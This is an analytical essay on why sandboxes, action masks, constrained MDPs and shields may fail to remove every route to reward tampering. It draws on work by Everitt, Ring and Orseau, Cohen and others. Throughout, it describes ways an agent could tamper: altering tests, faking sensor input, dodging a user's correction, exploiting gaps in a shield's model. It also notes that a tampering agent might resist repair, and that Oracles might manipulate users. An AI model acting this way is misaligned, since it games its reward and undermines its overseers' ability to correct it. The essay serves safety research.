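# Why Sandboxing and Action Restrictions Cannot Remove Every Opportunity for Reward Tampering

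## How reward reaches a learning agent, and what isolation is meant to do

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. After the agent acts, a separate process turns the result into a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Reward tampering occurs when the agent gets a high reward by improperly influencing the process that produces it. Engineers guard against this mostly by running the agent in a closed-off computing environment or taking certain actions away from it. Several researchers argue that such confinement can never be complete, because the process that scores an agent has to respond to what the agent does. If they are right, developers also need agents that have nothing to gain from tampering.

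### The basic loop

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the basic terms. A state is the information the agent has about its situation. An action is anything the agent can choose to do in that state. The policy is the rule for choosing actions based on states, and it may involve chance. After each action the environment sends back a single number, the reward, and the agent's only objective is to maximize the total reward over the long run. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to try actions and see what reward each one brings.

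A later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, writes the loop as a sequence of state, action, reward, new state, new action, and so on. In its notation, A(s) is the set of actions open to the agent in state s, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to the new state s′ and the reward r.

Language models fit this scheme a little awkwardly. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and an action is the next word or word fragment. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the reward as usually zero until the text ends, when the whole text receives a single reward.

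### Two rewards, followed from output to number

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong for training coding agents. Each task consists of a problem statement, a software repository and a verifier, a program that checks the result by running code. A harness (the software that gives the language model its tools and manages what it sees) shows the model the current situation. The model writes some text, perhaps a request to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, and the loop repeats. When the agent has finished, the verifier examines the repository as the agent left it and returns 1 or 0, which is the agent's entire reward for the session, regardless of its length.

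The digit then goes to the trainer, which compares several attempts at the same task. It takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with a positive result become more likely, and attempts with a negative one less so. If four attempts out of eight pass, each pass gets about +1 and each failure about −1. If only one passes, it gets roughly +2.5. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. A single improper pass among seven honest failures therefore changes the model more than an honest pass on an easier task would. Du and colleagues make the general point that the learning signal is only as trustworthy as the sandbox and the verifier.

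No program can check whether a chatbot's answer was helpful in the way it can check whether code runs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual substitute for such a check. People give feedback on samples of the agent's behaviour, for instance by choosing the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns from that feedback to predict what people will approve of, and it supplies the rewards for training. This spares people from scoring every answer. Their ratings affect the chatbot indirectly, by changing the reward model, which then scores many later answers. Both models learn at the same time in this scheme, so the people whose feedback will shape the agent's later rewards are reading its current output.

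Each of these rewards passes through a chain of physical things:

| Stage | Coding agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Text and commands that change files on a disk | Text on a rater's screen and in the reward model's input |
| Observer | The verifier, which runs on the final state of the files | A person, and the reward model |
| Standard of success | Test files and expected results in storage | Stored ratings, and the reward model's learned parameters |
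| Calculation | A server's processor and memory | A server's processor and memory |
| Delivery | Network links and a data buffer that feed the trainer | The same |

*INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a coding environment that runs up to 15 test cases per problem, with more than 4,000 sandboxes running at once. The builders aimed to fit 256 sandboxes on each machine. A gateway passes commands in, and a privileged helper program beside each sandbox executes them.

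### Outside the world, or part of it

Textbook diagrams draw the reward as an arrow coming in from the environment, which *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats as a convention. The reward computation counts as external to the agent because it defines the agent's task, and so it "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". Researchers call this idealisation Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as dualist, since nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and touches it only through a controller and a screen, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve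 and is made of the same material as the rest of it. Like Emmy, real machines and the devices that reward them are part of the world around them. As *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) points out, even a reward as abstract as the score in a board game "must be computed somewhere", in a sensor or a set of transistors. The textbook's condition rules out only arbitrary changes, so an agent that meets it may still be able to influence its reward in limited ways.

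### Tampering and gaming

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "reward process" for everything that provides the agent with rewards: the implemented reward function, the mechanism that collects its input data, and any means by which users update it. Reward tampering is improper influence on that process. The paper distinguishes it from reward gaming, where the process works as built but rewards the wrong thing.

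The standard example of gaming is a boat race. As the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) retells it, the agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning, so it circled a small area collecting the same items and never finished. The scoring was not broken. Leike and colleagues illustrate tampering with the game Super Mario World, which has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. An agent could in theory use this flaw to raise its own score, though they admit the example is somewhat contrived.

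News reports and many papers use "reward hacking" both for exploiting an inaccurate reward function and for tampering with the reward itself, but the remedies differ. A more accurate reward function would have prevented the boat's behavior, but it would not stop an agent that can overwrite its score. For that problem, Leike and colleagues focus on the integrity of the software, the hardware and the feedback.

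The line between gaming and tampering is mostly clear in the two running examples. A coding agent is gaming if it writes a program that is fitted to the known tests but otherwise useless, and tampering if it alters the tests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that language models trained on human feedback often produce text that the learned reward function scores very highly and people score badly. This is also gaming, because the reward model is wrong but intact.

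Human raters make it harder to say what counts as improper influence. Everitt and colleagues base their definition on the designers' assumptions. Users assume that certain conditions will hold, such as that nobody has edited the scoring code or corrupted the feedback, and an agent tampers with its reward function when it causes one of those conditions to fail. By this standard, a chatbot that wins approval with a correct answer influences its rater as the designers intended. Flattery is harder to classify. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms affect users' emotions to get more "likes", which they would count as tampering if it is true and the intended task is to serve useful content.

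### What engineers restrict, and why

A sandbox is a computing environment that cuts a program off from everything outside it except the connections its builders approve. A model in training writes code that no human has read, and the system has to run thousands of such programs side by side. These are the everyday reasons for using a sandbox, and they have little to do with deliberate misbehaviour by the model. *INTELLECT-3* describes a software layer that protects the host machine from exploits in this code, together with network rules that limit what a sandbox can contact. Du and colleagues start each attempt in a fresh sandbox and cap its use of processor and memory, so that one runaway program does not slow the others.

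They also defend the reward itself, because they had seen agents take shortcuts that exposed grading information and had seen faults in the environment make the reward independent of the agent's actions. In their system, the agent cannot modify the component that controls network access, and the repository's history stays hidden while the agent works.

An action restriction is a rule or filter that prevents an agent from producing some outputs. The textbook gives a mild example, a robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot can search, wait or recharge when its battery is low, but the designers leave out recharging when the battery is high because it would be foolish. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI* (2025) describes the general technique, action masking, which filters out invalid actions. Designers might restrict a coding agent by blocking certain commands or not giving it a web browser.

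In the textbook's notation, an action restriction shrinks A(s). A sandbox can leave A(s) as it is and change p instead, so the agent can still try to contact an outside machine, but the attempt has no effect. Neither measure can entirely cut the link between action and reward, because an agent whose actions did not affect its reward would have nothing to learn from.

### Opportunity and incentive

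A tampering opportunity is an available course of action that would improperly influence the reward process, whether or not the agent would ever take it. An agent has a tampering incentive if taking such an opportunity would help it achieve its objective. Everitt and colleagues' definition of an instrumental goal includes both. An event is an instrumental goal, something the agent has reason to bring about as a means to reward, only if the agent can cause it and it would raise the reward the agent observes.

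A coding agent that can write to the folder holding its own tests has an opportunity to tamper with its reward. It also has an incentive, because its reward is whatever the verifier returns. If an engineer makes the folder read-only, that opportunity disappears, but the agent still has an incentive to use any other route the engineer has missed. Conversely, an agent that received the maximum reward whatever it did would have no incentive to tamper, however many opportunities it had, but it would also have no reason to do its work. Everitt and colleagues look for designs that remove the incentive to tamper and still give the agent a reason to do the task.

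A reward-maximising agent may have an incentive to tamper with its reward. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. For a pure reward maximiser, taking control of the button works better than figuring out what the programmers want. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a similar conclusion by considering how an agent learns what its reward means. Their idealised agent gets a large reward when something about the world is satisfactory, and it has to infer what. It could hypothesise that the state of the world satisfied us, or that the sending of the reward did. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, and an agent that acts on it has reason to intervene in how its reward arrives. This argument concerns advanced agents in the abstract and leaves open whether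 a given sandbox would stop them.

An incentive, in this sense, is a property of an objective, and the agent need not want or plan to tamper. It may never notice that tampering would increase its reward. An agent may also stumble on a way to tamper during training without planning to, and the algorithm will make that behaviour more likely because it uses only the reward it receives.

### The claim, in two strengths

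The strong form of the claim is that no restriction can ever remove every opportunity for reward tampering. The conditional form limits this to cases where the agent stays capable and useful and its reward process responds to its output.

Published statements are mostly more careful than either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* comes close to the strong form when it concludes that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because some sequences of actions would physically replace it. But this conclusion is about agents that act broadly enough, and the paper recommends sandboxes as useful while warning that they will not catch every bug. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to keep working indefinitely as agents improve, since a sufficiently capable agent "may find ways around most defenses". This is a forecast,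 and it leaves open the possibility that some defenses will hold. Leike and colleagues were less worried in 2018, writing that tampering of the Super Mario kind might or might not matter in practice, depending on how carefully people follow good software design.

The strong form has a simple counterexample: a program that can print only one fixed, harmless word has no opportunity to tamper, though it is also useless. The conditional form excludes such cases, but it depends heavily on its conditions. "Capable" has to mean something other than "able to get past any defence", or the claim becomes true by definition. A reward process can also respond to an agent without being obviously open to abuse. For example, it is hard to see how an agent could improperly obtain reward from a short program that compares one typed number with a stored answer. The argument therefore needs a further premise,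 that any channel wide enough for useful work is also wide enough for misuse. Most of the dispute is about whether that premise is true.

Only a proof could establish that no restriction works, and it would hold only under its assumptions. Such a proof might use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what can affect what, or older theorems from computer security. A sealed system that still did valuable work would be strong evidence against the claim. Experiments can show that a particular agent takes an opportunity within its reach, or that a change in training makes it stop. An experiment in which nothing happens is harder to interpret, because the agent may have lacked the opportunity, the incentive or the skill to notice. Case reports, such as those on the training and test environments whose restrictions failed in 2026, show that restrictions working engineers relied on can fail,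 but not that better ones were impossible.

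## Theory: the causal argument that a route to the reward remains

The causal argument starts from what all learning set-ups have in common. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can learn a task from reward only if its reward depends on what it does.
2. The reward process is part of the world that the agent's actions affect.
3. A restriction takes away some actions, or makes them ineffective, but leaves the dependence in premise 1 in place.
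4. So a route from the agent's actions to its reward stays open, and the agent can use it to tamper unless every remaining action leaves the reward process working as intended.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, since an agent learns nothing from a reward it cannot affect. Premise 2 contradicts the Cartesian framing, in which agents exist outside their environment. Ring and Orseau (2011) call this usual assumption strong and unrealistic in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Premise 3 follows from premise 1 for any restriction that still lets the agent learn.

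The first half of the conclusion is therefore safe to accept, but it is weak because the open route may be the honest one. A coding agent that fixes a bug and receives a reward of 1 has causally influenced its reward, as its designers hoped. Whether the agent can also tamper with its reward depends entirely on the "unless" clause. To trust a sandbox, one has to believe that the clause describes it. Anyone who thinks no sandbox is enough has to explain why the clause never applies to a useful agent.

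### Reading a causal influence diagram

This disagreement can be stated more precisely with causal influence diagrams. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines one as a graph with three kinds of node, whose arrows never form a loop. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it tries to maximise, and circles are everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond shows a possible causal effect, while an arrow into a square shows only what information the agent has when it decides.

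One of their examples is an algorithm that picks posts for a user and tries to maximise clicks. In the causal diagram, an arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, since people click on what interests them. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from the opinions to the clicks. The designers want the algorithm to use the direct route, without changing the user's opinions.

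The paper uses a hypothetical to test whether the algorithm can gain clicks by changing the user's opinions. The user sees the post they would ordinarily have seen, but holds the opinions that a different post would have produced. If the number of clicks changes, the algorithm can influence its objective through opinions. The corresponding test on the graph is whether a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the opinions to the clicks.

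If there is no such chain, the influence is impossible. Each node in the diagram has a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and an independent random term. Changing a decision can therefore alter only the nodes downstream of it, however clever the agent is.

The presence of a causal chain proves much less than its absence, because a function may ignore one of its inputs. For example, if a verifier opens the whole file that a coding agent has written, the diagram has an arrow from the agent's comments in the code to its score, but rewording a comment will normally leave the score unchanged. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a diagram can establish that an agent has no instrumental goal of a certain kind but can never establish that it has one. A cleverer reading of the graph could not do better. *Agent Incentives* proves that its test for this kind of influence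 is complete, meaning that whenever the chain is present, at least one set of functions fits the diagram and makes the influence real. Finding out whether the actual functions do this requires examining the functions themselves.

The impossibility result also depends on the diagram being accurate, since each missing arrow is an assumption. An engineer who draws no arrow from an agent's commands to the scoring machine's memory may be right. But if there is a side channel, a route of influence that the designers did not intend, the proof does not apply to the actual machine, even though it is valid for the diagram.

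### Two places to tamper

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two types of tampering by where in the reward process they happen. The first is reward-function tampering. At time t the agent observes the reward

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θᴿₜ stands for the parameters of the scoring rule then in force, such as the number of points for each diamond. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θᴿ\*), which is the same formula with the parameters the designers had in mind. The rule in force can change between steps, according to the probabilities

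P(Θᴿₜ₊₁ | Θᴿₜ, Θᴿ\*, Sₜ, Aₜ)

This expression covers both the user's corrections, which pull the rule towards Θᴿ\*, and the effects of the agent's own action Aₜ. The action's effects count as tampering only if they break a condition the users rely on.

The second type is input tampering, in which the scoring rule stays as it was and the agent corrupts the information that goes into it. A reward function rarely has access to the world itself. It works from an observation,

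Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

where Θᴼₜ describes how the features that matter for the task show up in the data. Some changes in this relationship are innocent, as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows a different part of the room. Tampering begins when the agent pushes Θᴼₜ outside the range the designers intended. One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving.

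Holding a picture in front of a camera shows why the definition refers to features that matter for the task. The camera still works perfectly, because it captures whatever is in front of it, but the relationship between its image and the diamonds it was meant to count has changed.

In the diagrams, honest work follows the chain from action to state to reward. Reward-function tampering goes from action to Θᴿ to reward, and input tampering goes from action to Θᴼ to observation to reward. In these terms, isolating the scoring code means removing every chain from the agent's actions to Θᴿ. If a sandbox really does this, reward-function tampering is impossible however capable the agent is, which is a considerable advantage of sandboxing.

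The other type is harder to cut off. An honest agent earns its reward by changing the world in ways the sensors register, so the sensors have to respond to the effects of its actions. Designers can protect a camera from being altered, but the agent may still be able to arrange what is in front of it. A scoring rule learned from people adds a further difficulty, because people rate the agent's output and their ratings change Θᴿ. The system needs this chain from action to Θᴿ to learn what people want. Designers could remove the chain by fixing the rule in advance, but then people's ratings could no longer correct the rule.

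Separating the reward process from the agent can strengthen the incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent which shares its sensors with the reward function loses information it needs when it fakes the data. If the two have separate sensors, the agent can fake the data from the reward function's sensors and still get accurate information from its own. A coding agent is in roughly this position, because it reads its own terminal while the verifier examines the files separately.

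### Rocks and diamonds

For both types of tampering, Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard reward-maximising agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper, because a chain of arrows in a causal diagram can show only that such a goal is possible. They then build small grid worlds in which the agent does have this goal.

In the main one, an agent walks around a board and pushes objects by walking into them. There are one diamond, two rocks and a goal area, and the reward at each step is

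Rₜ = Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the board. When the agent steps on that tile, the parameter changes sign. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters start out with these values swapped, and the designers rely on the agent's visit to correct them. They assume that the agent will visit the user and stay off the parameter tiles.

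An agent that behaves as hoped visits the user and then brings in the diamond, and receives a reward of 1 per step. An agent that maximises observed reward avoids the user, steps on the diamond parameter so that both values are +1, and collects all three objects, for a reward of 3.

Suppose the designers notice this and wall off both parameter tiles, a variant that extends the published example. The agent can no longer edit its scoring rule. But it can still walk around the user, so that the faulty rule stays in force, and bring in the two rocks:

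| Course of action | Θ(diamond) | Θ(rock) | In the goal area | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, do the intended task | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 |
| Avoid the user, change the diamond parameter | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 |
| Parameter tiles walled off, avoid the user | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 |

In the last row, the agent tampers by staying away from somebody. The designers permit each individual move it makes, so this kind of tampering is hard to put on a list of banned actions.

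A second restriction would solve the problem, though. If the designers add a wall so that the agent can reach the rocks only by crossing the user's tile, the correction happens before the agent can collect anything. The most it can then earn is 1, by doing the intended task, so the board contains no tampering opportunity. The grid shows how one sensible restriction can leave another route open, and also how designers who know every tile and rule can close them all.

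The grid also shows the difference between an opportunity to tamper and an incentive to do so. Tampering takes time, so it may not increase the total reward in a short episode. Suppose the honest agent needs 10 steps to put its diamond in place and the tampering agent needs 20 to get all three objects. Not counting any reward before then, in an episode of m steps the honest agent earns m − 10 and the tampering agent earns 3(m − 20). Tampering earns more only if the episode lasts more than 25 steps, but the agent can step on the tiles in shorter episodes too.

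In the paper's other grid, the agent can tamper with its input. It sees only four tiles at a time, and by visiting a certain place it can add a fake diamond to its view, which moves with it. Once fake diamonds cover all four tiles, the agent walks up to the goal area and the reward function counts four diamonds, although the board has only one.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter about the same work, describes a version where the reward rule consists of words on the board that the agent can push around. A standard learning agent trained there soon discovered that changing the rule brought more reward. It collected more reward than an agent designed to judge its plans by the current rule, but did much worse at collecting diamonds. So trial and error was enough to find the route, at least on a board that small.

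Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will scale indefinitely with agents' capabilities. They argue that any non-trivial real-world task needs a highly complex mechanism to determine whether the agent has completed it, and that the agent may influence this mechanism improperly. In the gridworld examples, the mechanism is a line of arithmetic and a user who always gives the same correction, whereas a human user's correction depends on what that person has seen and come to believe, often with the agent's help. The doubt about scaling is plausible for tasks judged in that way, but it is a view about complexity and capability that no diagram in the paper proves.

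### What a reward maximiser would do with an opening

Ring and Orseau had examined the incentive in much more general terms ten years earlier. Their agent is an ideal learner patterned on AIXI, and they give it what they call a delusion box, meaning any mechanism that lets an agent modify its own inputs. Each action has two parts. One part acts on the ordinary environment. The other is a program that the box applies to whatever the environment sends back, so that the agent receives

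oₜ = d(aₜ, oᵉₜ)

in place of the original observation oᵉₜ. Reward is a number between 0 and 1 and forms part of the observation. The agent can therefore program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step.

At first the agent doesn't know whether it has such a box. Let P be the probability it gives to having one, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Trying to use the box is worth more than P per step. Honest work is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that an agent without a box would always earn the maximum. Comparing the two, the agent will use the box at the latest when

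P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work yields 0.5 on average, being two-thirds sure that the box exists is enough for the agent to switch. If honest work yields 0.9, the agent may need to be up to about 91 per cent sure. An agent that is already doing well has less to gain and so needs more evidence, but it will still switch at some level of confidence if its average is below 1.

Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs would also use the box. Of the four kinds they consider, only an agent that seeks knowledge would not rely on the box, because it would learn little from observations it had programmed itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments about the other three are written in a formal style but are not complete proofs.

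If the environment can also alter the agent's program, then in a simplified case the reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. Its reward is already at the maximum and will stay there as long as its program runs unchanged, so it only has to guard against changes to the program. If this carries over to real systems, an agent that has tampered successfully still has reason to resist anyone who tries to repair the damage.

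A proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) models reward tampering as a single action, REWIRE, which guarantees the agent a fixed top reward r̄ at every later step. The proof assumes that r̄ exceeds anything the agent can earn legitimately. If the agent discounts each further step into the future by a factor γ, rewiring at once is worth r̄/(1 − γ), which is 100 when r̄ = 1 and γ = 0.99. Honest work that never yields more than 0.9 per step is worth at most 90, so an optimal agent rewires. This result depends on the gap between the two rewards, because an agent that could earn just as much from honest work would have no strict preference for tampering.

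Both models include the opening by assumption, so an engineer can accept all the mathematics and still believe that a certain sandbox contains no delusion box and no REWIRE action. Ring and Orseau expect such openings because, they argue, an agent in the real world will likely have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings. This may well be true of a robot, but a sandbox is meant to limit such control.

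### From a possible route to a probable one

Cohen and colleagues come closest to filling this gap, with six assumptions under which an advanced agent would intervene in its reward. Michael Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In the thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

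The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses equally well. The distal hypothesis, as Cohen calls it, is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera records. An agent that wants high reward over a long period has good reason to find out which is right. It can do so by placing a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which confirms the proximal hypothesis. After that, the agent can get the most reward by controlling what the camera records and making sure that nobody interferes.

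In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen goes through the assumptions one by one and considers where each might fail:

| Assumption | A case in which it may fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do | A program that wins at chess without any thought of where reward comes from |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | A "pessimistic" agent, built to be cautious under uncertainty |
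| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis | An agent that has only ever seen chess boards |
| 4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little | A myopic agent, which values only rewards in the near future |
| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough action space can probably manage it | An agent shut in with its human operator for each episode |
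| 6. It can beat a weaker player in any game that it is possible to win | An agent no cleverer than a brilliant person |

Critics of the first assumption argue that a trained agent need not be trying to get reward. They say people learn from reward signals in the brain but mostly don't try to maximise those signals. Cohen replies that an agent can't do some tasks without trying to get reward. For example, an agent that gets fifty tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out quickly what earns points, and he argues that it would then find the same strategy useful elsewhere. He also thinks the comparison with people fails because human drives are partly innate. His reply is convincing about the video games, but whether the agent would use this strategy in every other task depends on how training generalises, which logic alone can't establish.

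One interviewer suggested fixing the camera problem by covering the lens a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the message would have to reach the agent through some physical signal, perhaps a button. The proximal hypothesis would then become "what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which is slightly more complicated but still fits all the data. He conceded that enough changes like this might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to ever consider, and said he would like people to investigate the idea.

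The camera example is a case of input tampering, which Cohen regards as the central problem. He calls reward-function tampering a phantom problem for agents that plan with a model of the world, because an agent that already has its reward function doesn't need to model it as an object that might change. If Cohen is right, isolating the scoring code protects against the lesser danger. Everitt and colleagues accept that their definition depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function.

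The fifth assumption matters most for sandboxes. Under it, if no conceivable proof could rule out an achievement, we have reason to expect that an agent can manage it. This is reasonable for an agent with many ways to act in an open world, but less secure for a confined one. Restrictions are meant to leave the agent few possible actions, and designers may hope to leave so few that they can find such a proof.

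Cohen thinks an agent could be prevented from tampering with its reward. One of his designs, Boxed Myopic AI, encloses an agent with its operator and gives the agent no interest in anything after the episode ends. The design severely restricts the operator's movements, and tripwires end the episode if anything threatens the seal. He writes that such an arrangement could admit theoretical arguments against intervention in the reward. But he expects few developers to build one. His estimate, which he calls deliberately optimistic, is a 15 per cent chance that the fifth assumption fails for at least a tenth of very advanced agents. This estimate concerns what developers will choose to build, so it does not rule out a box that works.

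In later work, Cohen is more hopeful about agents without such a box. He reports in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023) that the assumptions can be avoided, and he proves safety theorems for idealised agents designed to be pessimistic.

### A game with nothing outside it

A program that learns chess by playing against itself is the best counterexample to the causal argument. Its only output is a legal move. A simulator updates the board, and a few lines of code award a point for checkmate.

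All three premises hold. The reward depends on the moves. The simulator runs on a physical computer, where each move changes the contents of memory. If a rule removed some legal moves, the reward would still depend on the rest. But the "unless" clause also applies. If every legal move from every position changes the board according to the rules and leaves the scoring code unchanged, then no game, however long, can break the rules or alter that code. Greater intelligence would help the program win but give it no other way to affect the score.

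Cohen also treats chess as an exception, for a different reason. For a program with knowledge only of chess, "the world is a chess board" is a far simpler theory than one that involves a planet and a computer running a simulation, and pawn moves are poorly suited to experimenting on the outside world. The counterexample doesn't depend on these points about incentive, because even a chess program that gave some probability to the true account of its situation could act on it only through chess moves.

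The program that prints one fixed word is useless, so it refuted only the strong form of the claim. The chess example also counts against the conditional form, since chess programs are extremely capable and closed worlds can produce useful results. Cohen mentions AlphaTensor, which searches a limited space of mathematical objects for better ways to multiply matrices. People can use what it finds anywhere, but their use gives the program no influence over its reward unless somebody changes the scoring in response.

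A closed simulation is safe only if the simulator does what its designers think it does. Super Mario is a simulation, but the bug in it lets a player run arbitrary code using only permitted button presses. A careful programmer can check that a simulator implements the rules of chess correctly, but checking a large commercial game is much harder. A filter that inspects one button press at a time would not detect the exploit, because each press is permitted.

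Chess moves also affect the computer's temperature and power consumption, and the rules of chess can't guarantee that no bizarre sequence of moves could disturb the memory that holds the score. On the strictest definition, such a sequence would be a tampering opportunity even if no agent could ever find it. The claim that the chess program has no tampering opportunities therefore depends on an assumption about hardware, though a very reasonable one.

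Cohen doubts that developers will be content with closed worlds. Someone has to notice which small formal problems are worth solving, and he expects advanced agents to become better at this than people, so their operators will see little point in confining them to toy problems. Most economically valuable work also requires contact with the real world. This is a prediction about demand, and the agents in wide use fit it because they write general-purpose code or talk to people.

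If an agent's remaining actions can reach the computers or people its scoring relies on, and nobody can show that those actions affect the reward process only as intended, then its designers can't justifiably conclude that they have removed every tampering opportunity. This applies to a coding agent whose verifier runs the code the agent has just written, until someone shows that the agent's actions have only the intended effects. It doesn't apply to a chess program with a carefully checked simulator. Asserting that a usable opportunity exists requires either Cohen's fifth assumption or an actual example.

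## Theory: what limits on an agent's actions can guarantee

If designers can't show that all of an agent's actions are harmless, they can remove actions until few enough remain to check. The simplest method is a fixed list of allowed actions, which is the same in every state. For example, a customer-service agent might have to choose every reply from four that a lawyer has approved.

Fixed lists of actions are crude, because the same action can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another. They also don't limit what the agent can achieve with the actions it still has. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an Oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They argue that most Oracles would still be motivated to use their answers to manipulate users and gain control over the world. One of their proposals is to limit how much information the Oracle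 can transmit.

### Budgets for unsafe behaviour

A constrained Markov decision process is more flexible than a list. Each action brings a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within a limit d:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) and J_c(π) are the total reward and total cost that policy π can expect. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the framework to Altman (1999) and gives the usual way of solving it, which turns the limit into a penalty:

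min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. It rises while the agent is over its cost limit and falls while the agent is under it.

The limit applies to an average, so if tampering has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, a policy that tampers in one session out of a hundred still satisfies it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process that must stay below a maximum temperature, where the guarantee is statistical and single violations remain possible. In theory, setting d to zero would rule out violations, since a nonnegative cost can average zero only if it is always zero. But Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that penalty methods can't provably guarantee safety at any given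 time, so the agent may still break the limit while it is learning.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) depicts costs as signals that arrive from the environment alongside the reward, which is the Cartesian framing again. In a real system, some program or person has to detect reward tampering before the system can assign it a cost. Undetected tampering therefore adds no cost, and an agent could also lower its costs by interfering with the detector.

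### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks any agent action that a formal model marks as unsafe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their method needs a specification of what must never happen, written in a logical language for the order and timing of events, and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm treats the two as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that the abstraction allows. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still keep to the specification forever, however the environment responds in this game.

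One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add as much as 6 litres before it can close, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. This rule blocks the action before the tank overflows, whereas a filter that only detected overflow would act too late.

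Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the real environment behaves only in ways the abstraction allows, every sequence of events that the agent and the shield produce together satisfies the specification. This holds during and after training and for any method of choosing actions, so a more capable agent is no more able to break the specification. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far.

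The proof establishes that a violation can occur only after the abstraction has turned out to be wrong. When the environment contradicts the abstraction, the construction counts the game as won by the shield and moves to what the paper calls a "paradise state", where the shield has no further obligations. For example, if the tank springs a leak and the level falls faster than 1 litre per second, the proof no longer applies.

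An effect that a shield's model leaves out may not show up anywhere in the shield's observations. The shield's output depends only on its record of actions and observations, described in the model's terms. If two actions have the same description but one improperly raises the agent's reward, the shield has to permit both or block both. It can prevent the tampering only by also blocking the harmless action, and its designers have no reason to do that if they don't know about the difference.

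A shield for a coding agent could block every command that writes to the test folder, provided its model correctly represents which commands do so. It could not distinguish an honest explanation of the code from one that misleads a human rater, unless the model also represented what the rater will come to believe. It also could not block an effect on the hardware that was missing from the model.

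### Getting the model from data

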